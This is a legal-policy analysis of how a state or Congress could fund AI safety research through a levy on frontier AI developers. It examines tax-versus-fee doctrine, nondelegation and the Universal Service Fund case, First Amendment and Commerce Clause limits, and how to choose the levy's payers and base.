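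Edison objected to the PUC's delegation to the California Energy Commission, which administers 80 percent of the money (the utilities administer the rest). The California Court of Appeal held that an agency may delegate day-to-day administration if it keeps control of policy. The PUC set the criteria for grants, reviewed detailed spending plans every three years, and could change those plans. Administrators could move no more than 5 percent of the funds between approved categories. The arrangement would have been harder to defend if the Energy Commission had been free to choose its own research agenda.

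A state AI agency could copy these controls, but it would not have the PUC's constitutional powers. The legislature would first have to authorize it to charge developers, and payers could argue that this law was itself the change in statute that needed a two-thirds vote.

### When the state prefers to call it a tax

A state that wants its levy treated as a fee under its own constitution may want it treated as a tax when payers sue in federal court. The Tax Injunction Act of 1937 stops federal district courts from blocking a state tax, or declaring it invalid, if the state's own courts offer an adequate remedy, but it does not protect regulatory fees. Before the Act, companies from other states withheld large sums while they sued, and some states settled for less than they were owed. Payers can still raise federal constitutional claims in state court.

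To distinguish taxes from fees, federal courts mostly use a test from San Juan Cellular, a 1992 case about a 3 percent charge on a telephone company's revenue in Puerto Rico. Judge Stephen Breyer, a future Supreme Court justice, wrote that a legislature typically imposes a tax on many people and spends it for the whole community, while a regulator typically imposes a fee on the businesses it regulates. For charges that fall in between, courts look at who imposed the charge, who pays it and, above all, how the government uses the money. The Puerto Rico charge was a fee because a regulator imposed it and spent it on its own work, including specialised investigations and studies.

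*Bidart Brothers, a California Corporation v. The California Apple Commission* (1996), a Ninth Circuit decision, held that a levy on apple growers was not a tax either. Growers had voted to create the commission, which charged a quarter of a cent a pound, mostly to promote apples, though it could also fund research on growing them. If growers voted to close the commission, they would get the remaining money back. California argued that a healthy apple industry benefited everyone, but the court considered that benefit too indirect to make the levy a tax. Because the levy was not a tax, Bidart, which grew about a tenth of the state's apples, could pursue its First Amendment claim in federal court. The trial court had already ordered the commission to hold Bidart's payments unspent in a separate account.

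New York's 2018 opioid surcharge law required 97 manufacturers and distributors to pay a combined $100 million a year for six years, in proportion to their sales in the state. The money went into a separate fund for addiction treatment, prevention and education, and prescription monitoring. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. James* (2020), the Second Circuit held that the surcharge was a tax, so the federal trial court should not have blocked it.

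The legislature imposed the surcharge itself, and the law applied to every company that sold opioids in New York, however few there were. The surcharge funded programmes that helped the public rather than the companies, and it did not cover the cost of regulating the industry. It was a tax even though the money went into a separate fund and the law did not use the word "tax". The Second Circuit added that a charge on an industry for the unusual costs the industry creates is still a tax. In October 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Healthcare Distribution Alliance v. James* (2021).

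That reasoning would probably make California's lead fee a tax under the Tax Injunction Act, even though it is a fee under California's constitution. The classifications can differ because the federal Act protects state budgets, while the two-thirds rule limits state legislatures. A legislature that charges AI developers for public safety research can expect the Act to apply. If it gives the money to a board that the developers control, the levy starts to resemble the apple growers' levy, and developers may be able to challenge it in federal court.

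Keeping New York's surcharge out of federal court did not preserve the law's ban on pass-through, which stopped companies from recovering the cost from their customers. A ban covering only New York sales would let companies recover the cost from buyers in other states, while a ban covering all sales would control prices in those states. The trial judge held that the ban violated the Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with trade between states (Insurance Journal, *Judge Blocks New York from Enforcing Opioid Surcharge on Companies*, 2018). New York did not defend the ban on appeal, and for later sales it replaced the surcharge with an excise tax that allowed pass-through.

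Distributors then sued in state court for $57.4 million they had paid. They argued that the whole law should fall with the ban, and that charging them for sales made before the law existed was unfair. In the New York Appellate Division's *AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation v New York State Department of Health* (2024), three of the five judges kept the payment for 2018 but struck it down for 2017. They reasoned that the law reached back 15½ months to the start of 2017 without warning payers, and that wanting revenue was a weak justification for this. The majority called it a close question whether the rest of the law could survive without the ban, even though the law had a clause saying the rest should survive if a court struck down one part. That November, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed both sides' appeals in *AmerisourceBergen Drug Corp. v N. Y. State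 Dept. of Health* (2024) because the order was not final.

### Federal limits on a state AI levy

The Commerce Clause also limits how much of a national business a state may tax. Under Complete Auto Transit v. Brady (1977), the business must have a substantial connection to the state, and the tax must be fairly apportioned, not discriminate against interstate commerce, and be fairly related to what the state provides. To test apportionment, courts ask what would happen if every state copied the tax. If all fifty states charged every AI developer with customers there a flat $1 million, a developer selling nationwide would owe $50 million, while one selling in a single state would owe $1 million, so such a charge would probably fail. New York divided its opioid surcharge according to in-state sales, which is a safer model.

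The Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that Congress made permanent in 2016, bars states from taxing online transactions more heavily than similar transactions conducted by other means. Opponents of Maryland's digital advertising tax have relied on it. A levy on subscriptions to online AI models could face the same objection, although a chatbot has no obvious offline equivalent. A levy on computing power is less vulnerable to this objection because the state would not be charging for an online sale. The Act exempts fees for a specific service or benefit, but it would be hard to fit a charge for open research within that exemption.

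In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. The order cannot cancel a state levy by itself, so the task force would need to show that the levy violates the Constitution or a federal statute. The Tax Injunction Act might not keep that lawsuit out of federal court. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not stop the United States from suing to protect itself against unconstitutional state taxes. It is less clear whether the government could use that exception on behalf of private AI developers.

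Congress has much more power than the president to block a state levy. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that restricted taxes and fees, except for fees that were reasonable, based on cost and no harsher on AI than on comparable systems. A levy that charged only AI developers for general safety research would probably not have qualified for the exception. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but proposals to override state AI laws were still circulating in Congress in autumn 2026. A state could reduce the risk by taxing the profits of all large companies and earmarking part of the revenue for AI safety research. That tax would be harder to attack as an AI law, but companies with no part in developing AI would also have to pay it.

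## Setting the rate without giving away the legislature's power

Even when Congress clearly authorises a levy, payers may argue that letting an agency choose the rate gives away Congress's legislative power. The nondelegation doctrine, the US rule against giving away that power, applies to taxes and fees alike, so choosing one over the other gives a drafter no advantage under the doctrine. The outcome depends on how closely Congress guides the officials who set the rate.

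The health insurers' levy raises little difficulty because a formula fixes its rate. A levy whose rate depends on how much the agency decides to spend is a harder case. The main authority on such levies is *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a charge on telephone companies for which the statute sets neither a rate nor a cap.

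### The intelligible principle

The test in that case dates from J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States (1928). Congress had set import duties and let the president raise or lower them by up to 50 percent to equalise production costs between the United States and competing countries. The duty on barium dioxide, set at four cents a pound, could therefore range from two to six cents. A taxpayer argued that Congress had less freedom to delegate when it was taxing. Chief Justice Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this argument. He held that Congress may give officials discretion over a duty, or over anything else, if it lays down an "intelligible principle" that they must follow.

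In later cases the Court has asked whether Congress made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Courts and the public should be able to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress has to give more guidance when it grants wider power.

The test is lenient. Only two statutory provisions have failed it, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of certain petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so, and the other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for trade and industry across the country. The Court has accepted instructions to set "just and reasonable" rates, to regulate in the "public interest" and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

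Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline (1989) concerned charges that pipeline operators paid towards federal safety regulation. The challenger argued that Congress must give stricter guidelines when it delegates its taxing power than when it delegates other powers. The Court unanimously disagreed, finding no basis for that distinction in the Constitution's text or in American history. It therefore did not need to decide whether the charges were taxes or fees.

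Both cases involved numerical limits, though. The tariff could move only within its 50 percent band, and the pipeline charges could not exceed 105 percent of the money Congress had appropriated for that year. Neither decision settled whether a levy without a numerical limit would be upheld.

### The charge on the phone bill

Congress told the FCC in 1934 to make communications services available to everyone at reasonable prices, a goal now called universal service. For decades regulators pursued it mostly through hidden subsidies. Long-distance callers paid more so that local callers could pay less, and urban customers subsidised rural ones. In 1996 Congress replaced these with open payments. Section 254 of the amended Communications Act requires every company that carries interstate telecommunications to contribute to the Universal Service Fund.

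The fund pays for four programmes. One lowers phone bills for people on low incomes, usually by $9.25 a month. The others support service in rural and other areas that are expensive to serve, connections for schools and libraries, and telemedicine at rural hospitals.

Every quarter the FCC works out a percentage called the contribution factor:

contribution factor = projected programme costs ÷ projected revenue of all contributing carriers

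A carrier owes its own projected revenue multiplied by that factor. If the programmes, with overheads, will cost 25 percent of all carriers' revenue, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million. It may recover the money from its customers.

The formula by itself sets no limit, because if the FCC doubled the cost of its programmes, the factor would double too. Any limit has to come from the rules on which programmes the FCC may run, and most of the argument in the case was about how strict those rules were.

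For the first quarter of 2022 the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2 percent. The non-profit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers asked for zero instead, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC did not respond, the factor took effect, and the challengers went to court. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, they had already paid and might not have been able to get a refund. The justices heard the case anyway, because a factor lasts only three months, too short a time to finish a lawsuit, and the same payers would soon face another factor. Opponents of any levy whose rate changes every quarter likewise have a new rate to challenge each quarter.

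A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, upheld the levy in 2023, but the full court struck it down the next year. The full court doubted that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC could rely so heavily on the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit that projects the fund's costs. Without deciding either question, it held that the two delegations together violated the Constitution, even if each was lawful by itself. The judges thought this double delegation had no historical basis and hid from voters whether Congress, the FCC or USAC was responsible for the charge.

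### Why Congress did not need a number

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, considered the two delegations separately. The challengers mainly argued that a law that raises revenue must contain a definite limit, such as a fixed rate or a cap on the total. Kagan answered that the Court had refused in 1928 and again in 1989 to make a special rule for taxes. Such a rule would also endanger many existing laws. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges the regional Federal Reserve Banks whatever is "sufficient to pay its estimated expenses", under a statute that also contains no number.

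At oral argument the challengers tried to exempt the financial regulators by calling their charges fees and applying the new rule only to taxes. The 1974 cable television test for telling the two apart asks whether the payer gets a benefit that others do not share, and Kagan thought it was too hard to apply for so much to depend on it. Deposit insurance, for example, benefits the banks that pay for it but also depositors and the wider public. The carriers' main trade associations considered the charge before the Court a fee, while the government was willing to assume that it was a tax, and the majority left the question open.

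Kagan's last objection was that a numerical cap can be useless. A law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would pass the challengers' test while leaving the agency free to do almost anything, and a law with strict limits in words but no figure would fail. This shows that a number isn't always enough, but it is a weaker argument against requiring a realistic cap.

### Sufficient for what?

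After rejecting the special rule, Kagan applied the ordinary test. Congress told the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support universal service. The challengers argued that this word set only a minimum, but Kagan read it as setting a maximum too. She wrote that if you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrive, your friend has not followed the instructions. The FCC may collect slightly too much in one quarter and correct for it in the next, but it would break the law if it raised twice what it needed.

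Kagan acknowledged that such a ceiling limits an agency only as far as the law limits what the money is for. An agency that could define universal service however it liked could call any sum sufficient. She found that Congress had prevented this by defining both who gets help and what they get. The beneficiaries are people on low incomes or in rural and other high-cost areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC may generally subsidise a service for them only if a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it. The service must also be affordable, and essential to education, public health or public safety. She read each of these conditions as mandatory.

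Congress also called universal service an "evolving level" of service, which the challengers took as permission for the FCC to redefine it at will. Kagan saw no constitutional problem, because a programme tied forever to landlines would be obsolete by now and any newer service still has to meet the same conditions. She added that spending had been roughly steady. In inflation-adjusted terms, carriers paid $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024.

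Two other provisions of the statute let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. The challengers had made no separate argument about those provisions, so Kagan's majority opinion left their validity undecided in a footnote.

### Gorsuch's case for a rate or a cap

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He applied the intelligible-principle test too, but argued that a power as great as taxation calls for firmer limits. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had prescribed the rate. Congress had sometimes capped the total instead, but the only examples anyone had found were direct taxes on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

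Gorsuch thought fees were different because the government can charge only enough to offset a cost or a benefit. For example, officials set the charge for agricultural inspections of commercial aircraft by dividing the total cost of the inspections by the number of aircraft. A tax that funds a public programme has no such natural amount, and he thought the word "sufficient" did not supply one.

Gorsuch also accused the majority of rewriting the statute to save it. Congress had told the FCC to "consider" how many customers subscribe to a service, and for nearly two decades the FCC had taken this to mean that it must weigh every criterion but need not find every one satisfied. Kagan read the statute to require that each criterion be met. She relied partly on the government's lawyer, who told the Court the same, and partly on the rule that judges should read a statute as constitutional if they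 can. Gorsuch seems to have the stronger argument about the word "consider". He warned that the new reading could make existing programmes illegal, including subsidies for kinds of rural broadband that most households had not yet bought. Anyone who drafts a vague levy in the hope that judges will supply the limits runs the same risk that some of the projects it funds may become illegal, even if the levy survives.

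The two sides disagreed about how much the fund had grown. Gorsuch started from 1998, when it paid out about $2.29 billion, and found that the 2024 figure of $8.59 billion was nearly double that amount after inflation. Kagan started a year later because some programmes had barely begun in 1998. Her baseline more fairly measures how the FCC used its discretion once the programmes were running, though Gorsuch replied that a cap should control growth from the start. He also pointed out that the factor had risen from under 4 percent to nearly 37 percent, partly because the revenue it applied to had shrunk.

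He answered the $5 trillion example by saying that Congress would never pass such a cap because its members would have to explain it to voters. He conceded that some numbers would be too loose to count. An instruction to the tax authorities to collect $50 trillion in income tax, with nothing more, would probably fail. The justices disagreed about whether a levy needs a number, but neither side thought that just any number would do.

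Justice Kavanaugh, one of two members of the majority who wrote separately, thought that other doctrines had already eased many worries about broad delegation. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes a rule of great economic or political significance. He was concerned about delegation to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will. He did not think the FCC was formally one of them, but he would have found the case harder if it were. He might therefore vote against a research body that sets its own levy and is insulated from the president.

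Justice Jackson doubted that a separate rule against delegating power to private bodies exists, because she saw no support for it in the Constitution's text. The parties had not raised that point, so she joined the majority in applying the rule.

Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, took the decision as a sign that the Court was losing interest in a stricter nondelegation doctrine, most likely because of the two changes Kavanaugh mentioned. That may be right, but the dissenters were only two votes short of a majority, and the statute in dispute was far more detailed than one most people would write for a research fund.

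### What a private administrator may do

The challengers' second claim was that the FCC had handed its own power to USAC, violating the private nondelegation doctrine. Under that doctrine, private bodies may assist an agency but may not govern in its place. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in two coal cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the law in Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936) let the largest producers and mine workers in each district agree on wages and hours that smaller competitors then had to follow. The Court struck the law down. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins (1940).

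The Supreme Court upheld USAC's role in setting the factor. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, it must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear, and anyone it has wronged can have the FCC reconsider the matter from scratch. To help set the factor, the company adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts and estimates what the programmes will cost under eligibility rules that the FCC has written. The FCC receives the cost figures at least 60 days before the quarter starts and the revenue figures at least 30 days before. It can revise these figures before it announces the factor, and it can change the result for 14 days afterwards.

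The challengers objected that the FCC almost always accepted the company's figures. Kagan held that the approval rate did not matter so long as the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval. Frequent approval may mean that the two bodies settle their differences in private beforehand, or that the company's task leaves little room for dispute.

That left the Fifth Circuit's combination theory, which relied on a 2010 decision about an officer with two layers of protection against dismissal by the president. Each layer weakened the same presidential power, so together they weakened it more than either did alone. Kagan found no such link here, because one doctrine stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private bodies from governing. She reasoned that coming close to violating both does not make a scheme unlawful if it violates neither.

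A research board would be harder than USAC to defend as a mere adviser. USAC can estimate the cost of phone discounts from the number of eligible households. At $9.25 a month, discounts for a million households cost $111 million a year. A board that projects next year's research costs is making a policy decision about which research to do. Under a levy with no fixed total, the agency should therefore approve the board's research plan as well as its cost estimates. California's utilities commission kept that kind of control over its electricity research surcharge. If large companies in the industry sit on the board and can set the rate for their smaller rivals without an agency's approval, the arrangement starts to resemble the first coal law.

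### The rulings that followed

After deciding the case, the Court sent several other private nondelegation disputes back to the lower courts. The best known involve the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that proposes doping and safety rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and helps enforce them. These cases concern the corporation's enforcement powers rather than a levy, but they show that a levy administrator with similar powers may face a legal challenge.

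The Congressional Research Service reported that the Fifth Circuit again found a violation. The authority could investigate, impose fines and sue without the FTC's approval, and its penalties took effect immediately unless a judge or the FTC paused them. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, rejected a challenge to the law as a whole. It thought the possibility of later review was enough, and noted that the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get permission first. Requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026. Until the Court settles the matter, a private research administrator that only calculates the bills faces much less legal risk than one that also fines companies for not paying them.

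Consumers' Research and its allies soon challenged the universal service levy again, targeting the factor for the last quarter of 2025, which the FCC had proposed to set at 38.1 percent to cover $2.25 billion in projected costs. This time they won on a different ground. Writing for a Fifth Circuit panel in *Consumers' Research versus Federal Communications Commission*, Clement (2026) held that the FCC had no statutory authority to create USAC. *If at First You Don't Succeed*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Government Corporation Control Act lets an agency establish a corporation to act as an agency only under a law "specifically authorizing the action". Congress had never passed one for USAC. The panel cancelled the factor without reaching the constitutional arguments.

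That ruling does not contradict the 2025 decision. Gorsuch pointed out at the time that the challengers were not arguing that the FCC lacked statutory authority to pass duties to a private company. The new ruling directly affects one quarter's factor, but *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026) observes that its reasoning undermines the body that has run the fund for nearly 30 years. *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC and others had appealed by December 1, and that the ruling was due to take effect the following week, which the FCC said could disrupt the fund immediately.

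Congress could have prevented this dispute with a single sentence in 1996. A statute that imposes a research levy should authorise the agency to create a private administrator if the levy needs one.

### Writing a rate for research

If Congress told an agency to collect from an industry whatever is sufficient for "adequate safety research", it would borrow the word "sufficient" from the universal service statute upheld in 2025 without the definitions that gave it a meaning. One official could think $20 million a year adequate and the next could think $2 billion too little, and a court could not tell which had disobeyed Congress. Universal service has a rough stopping point because the FCC helps some people get what most people already have. Research has no obvious equivalent, since a good result usually leads to further questions.

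Such a statute could survive. The Court has upheld language about as vague, and a levy on one industry needs less guidance than a rule for the whole economy. A court might also save the statute by reading limits into it, though those limits would rule out some of the grants. But the part of section 254 it most resembles is probably the power to fund "additional" and "advanced" services, which the majority declined to defend.

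Congress could do better by defining a programme in the statute. It might list the hazards that researchers should study, say who may receive grants, and exclude work that companies already fund. It could also set an end point, such as one validated test for each listed hazard. The agency could add new hazards as the technology changed if they met criteria set in the statute, much as the FCC may move from landlines to newer services. Judges could enforce these terms, but the cost would still be unpredictable because nobody knows in advance how much work a reliable test will take. The agency would therefore have more control over the total than the FCC has over phone discounts.

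A fixed yearly sum removes that control. If Congress set the sum at $200 million and the payers' combined revenue were $50 billion, the agency would divide the sum by the revenue to get a rate of 0.4 percent. A company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $40 million. This is the universal service formula, except that Congress chooses the total. It should easily pass the majority's test if Congress also says what the money is for. The dissenters might still hesitate, because Gorsuch was unsure whether setting a total without a rate is enough for taxes other than property taxes.

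A statutory rate answers that doubt most directly. Congress could set it at 0.4 percent and let the agency raise or lower it by up to half if it makes specified findings, for example that approved projects will cost more or less than the levy is raising. That copies the 1928 tariff, which Gorsuch himself accepted as properly limited. On the same $50 billion, the levy would raise between $100 million and $300 million. If the industry's revenue grew tenfold, however, the levy could raise up to $3 billion, whether or not researchers could use it. A separate ceiling on the yearly total would prevent that.

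Another option, based on the pipeline law, is to cap the levy at a percentage of what Congress appropriates each year. With a 105 percent cap, the agency could collect $210 million if Congress appropriated $200 million. This limit is legally very secure because a unanimous Court has approved it, but the levy would depend on a yearly vote. A drafter who wants the research to survive a hostile Congress would do better to put the rate, the ceiling and a description of the programme in the original statute, and to let the agency adjust the rate only within those limits.

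## Choosing who pays and on what base

A levy on frontier AI developers would fall on a handful of companies, which would probably argue that the legislature has singled them out. The choice of base matters less in court than the choice of who pays, but it matters more over time, because if the base shrinks, the levy either raises less money or charges the remaining payers a higher rate.

### Singling out a few companies

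The constitutional guarantee of equal protection gives such companies little help, because courts usually ask only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for taxing businesses differently. Iowa once taxed slot-machine revenue at up to 36 percent at racetracks but only 20 percent on riverboats. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected an equal protection challenge in 2003, because the legislature might have wanted to help riverboats and the towns that depended on them. A legislature could defend an AI levy by saying that the largest models pose the largest risks, or that a few big payers are cheaper to audit than thousands of small ones. A state that openly favours its own firms faces more legal risk. In 1985 the Court held that promoting local insurers did not justify Alabama's higher tax on out-of-state insurers.

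The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish an identifiable person or group without a trial. A law can validly apply to a single person. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld one that placed Richard Nixon's presidential papers in government custody. A challenger must show that the law imposes punishment, and courts consider whether the burden resembles a historical punishment, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislature meant to punish. A levy charged at a published rate to fund future research should easily survive a challenge on this ground.

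After a leak shut down one of Consolidated Edison's nuclear reactors in 2000, New York passed a law that barred the utility from recovering the cost of the outage from its customers. The Second Circuit struck the law down in 2002 as a bill of attainder. A legislature that reacts to an AI accident by charging only the developer responsible would run a similar risk of having its law struck down. It is safer to define the payers by size or activity, so that other companies can meet the definition later.

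### Taxes on a few speakers

AI developers have a better argument against a levy if the law regards them as speakers. Minnesota used to tax the paper and ink that publishers consumed, exempting the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in Minneapolis Star (1983) because it applied only to the press and, within the press, fell on a few large papers. The Court worried that a government able to tax a few publishers separately can threaten them with a higher rate, while a high tax on every business would meet much wider resistance. It ruled this way even though it found no sign that Minnesota wanted to punish anyone.

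In Arkansas Writers' Project (1987), the Supreme Court struck down Arkansas's practice of taxing sales of general-interest magazines while exempting religious, professional, trade and sports journals, because officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether it owed the tax. In Leathers v. Medlock (1991), however, the Court let Arkansas extend its general sales tax to cable television while newspapers and magazines stayed exempt. The tax applied to about a hundred cable systems and to sellers of most other goods, and it did not depend on what the systems showed. A government may therefore tax some speakers more heavily than others if the tax does not single out the press, target a small group of speakers or depend on content.

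Developers can argue that a frontier levy targets a small group of speakers, because they decide what their models will and won't say, much as an editor would. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own standards. A revenue threshold that exempts all but a few very large companies would also look a lot like Minnesota's $100,000 exemption.

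The government could answer that the levy is the same whatever a model writes, and that much of the output is routine work for businesses. Under Minneapolis Star, a special tax could also be valid if a special characteristic of the press justified it. Minnesota only wanted revenue, whereas a safety levy responds to a danger of the technology itself. The Court accepted a similar argument in January 2025, when it upheld a law that singled out TikTok because of the platform's ties to China and the data it held. Developers would reply that general taxes could pay for the same research without singling them out.

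Courts have not settled whether model output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. A mother had brought the suit over the suicide of her son, who had used the chatbot. The judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts. If a higher court held that model output is speech, developers could bring a serious challenge to a levy on revenue or computing power, but the levy would probably survive if it had no exemption that depends on content.

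### Passing the cost to customers

The legislature decides which company owes a levy, but how much of it the company can pass on to customers depends largely on how many would leave over a higher price. If a developer that owes 0.4 percent of its revenue raises a $20 subscription to $20.08, its customers pay nearly all of the levy. Telephone companies usually show their universal service payment as a separate line on the bill, and FCC rules stop that line from exceeding the contribution factor, as the law firm TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025) explains.

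Listing a levy separately on bills shows customers whom to blame for the charge, which gives legislators a reason to ban the practice. In 2021, soon after enacting the first state tax on digital advertising revenue, Maryland barred companies from passing on the cost "by means of a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item". Trade associations sued, and the Tax Injunction Act kept most of their claims out of federal court, but not their First Amendment challenge to this ban.

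In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, unanimously struck down the ban in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman* (2025). Maryland conceded that companies could raise their prices by the exact amount of the tax and state that amount in a footnote to the invoice, so the ban restricted only one way of telling customers about the pass-through. It did not advance Maryland's stated aim of making companies bear the economic and legal responsibility for the tax, because customers pay just as much through a higher price as through a surcharge, and the statute made the companies legally liable whatever their invoices said. The Fourth Circuit concluded that the ban made sense only as a way to hide who was politically accountable.

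A legislature that wants to stop companies from passing a levy on to customers has to regulate prices. The Fourth Circuit distinguished a Kentucky law that barred telephone companies both from collecting a tax from customers and from stating it separately on the bill. Another appeals court had treated the first ban as a limit on conduct and only the second as a limit on speech. Price controls cause problems too, as New York found with its opioid surcharge. For a research levy, it is simpler to let companies list the charge on their bills and accept the complaints.

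### What happened to Maryland's tax

The 2025 ruling left the tax itself in force. A year later the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency despite its name, ordered refunds for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock TV. *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) shows several ways a state can choose the wrong payers and the wrong rate.

Only companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue owed Maryland's digital advertising tax, and the rate rose from 2.5 percent to 10 percent as that revenue grew. Two companies that each earned $10 million from advertising in Maryland could therefore owe $250,000 and $1 million because of their business elsewhere. The Maryland Tax Court held that both the threshold and the rates violated the Commerce Clause, which does not limit Congress in this way. A state AI levy would be safer if its threshold and rates depended only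 on revenue within the state.

The tax also violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, because Maryland did not tax similar advertising in print or on television. Maryland had cited a 2023 Arizona case in which the court allowed a tax on payroll software even though payroll work done by hand was untaxed. The Arizona court reasoned that automation, not the internet, had changed the service. The Maryland Tax Court found that case too different to justify an advertising tax, but it seems a much closer fit for a tax on AI that automates work people used to do.

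Finally, the Maryland tax exempted companies that were "primarily" in the business of news or broadcasting, but not those that mainly republished other people's content. This violated the First Amendment for much the same reason as the Arkansas magazine tax did. The Maryland Tax Court suggested exempting nonprofits instead. By the same logic, a drafter should avoid special rates for "educational" or "news" chatbots and, if the levy exempts anyone, exempt universities or nonprofits.

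The orders bind only the three companies (PwC, *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases*, 2026), and the state appealed in September (MediaPost, *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax*, 2026). Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar taxes (TaxProf Blog, *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next*, 2026). Maryland had expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year for its schools (Associated Press, *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax*, 2026). By July 2026, five years after the legislature passed the tax, the state had collected about $535.5 million and, according to the legal blog MSLaw, spent none of it because of the litigation. No court had yet issued a final judgment against the tax.

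### When the base shrinks

The universal service levy faces a shrinking base as well as lawsuits. Carriers paid under 4 percent of their assessed revenue in the late 1990s and nearly 37 percent by the time the Supreme Court ruled in 2025, a more than ninefold increase. According to Justice Gorsuch's figures, annual spending grew to about 3.75 times its 1998 level, before adjusting for inflation. Higher spending explains less than half of the rise in the rate, so assessed revenue must have fallen by more than half over those decades, as customers moved from telephone calls to broadband and apps that the levy does not cover.

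The way the FCC measures the base makes the problem worse. Carriers report the surcharges they collect from customers as revenue, so the FCC subtracts the money it needs (R) from total revenue (B) before it divides:

factor ≈ R ÷ (B − R)

If the programmes need 20 percent of total revenue, the factor is 25 percent. If they need 30 percent, it is about 43 percent.

The contribution factor rose from 38.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 38.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026 because revenue fell faster than the amount carriers had to supply. Revenue fell by 8 percent, from $7.87 billion, according to TLP's *FCC Announces 2025 Q4 USC Contribution Factor* (2025), to $7.22 billion, according to the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026). The amount carriers had to supply fell by 7 percent, from about $2.15 billion, as implied by the 38.1 percent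 factor, to $2.0 billion. The factor would have risen to about 42 percent if the FCC had not used $125 million of unspent money to hold it down.

The factor then reached 42 percent for the last quarter of 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*). In November, the projection for the next quarter was 48.3 percent (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). At that rate, a customer with $20 of interstate charges could pay another $9.66.

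The analyst Billy Jack Gregg argues that broadband providers should contribute to the Universal Service Fund (Broadband Breakfast, *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%*, 2026). Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, proposed in 2021 that large technology companies pay. The rising contribution factor has increased the pressure on a congressional working group (Randall, *Inside the race to rewrite the USF before phone bills explode*, 2026). Doubling total revenue would have cut the factor for the third quarter of 2026 from 38.8 percent to about 16 percent. But every industry that Congress adds to the base will lobby against joining it, so a broad base is easier to write at the start.

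A research levy with a fixed yearly total would also charge a higher rate as its base shrank. A fixed rate would protect the payers from that increase, but the research would lose money.

### Revenue, tokens, computing power or chips

New York already uses computing power to decide which developers its AI safety law covers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates' revenue, have to help pay to administer the law.

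Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single model above that threshold is enough to cover a developer, even if its training has only begun. But if better methods keep reducing the computing that a leading model needs, new developers could reach the frontier without crossing the threshold.

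Computing power is a less suitable base for a levy. Suppose a levy charged $10 million for every 10^26 training operations. A developer that trained an equally capable model with half the operations would pay half as much, although the model would be no safer. Developers would also pay for experiments, including safety experiments, that never led to a product.

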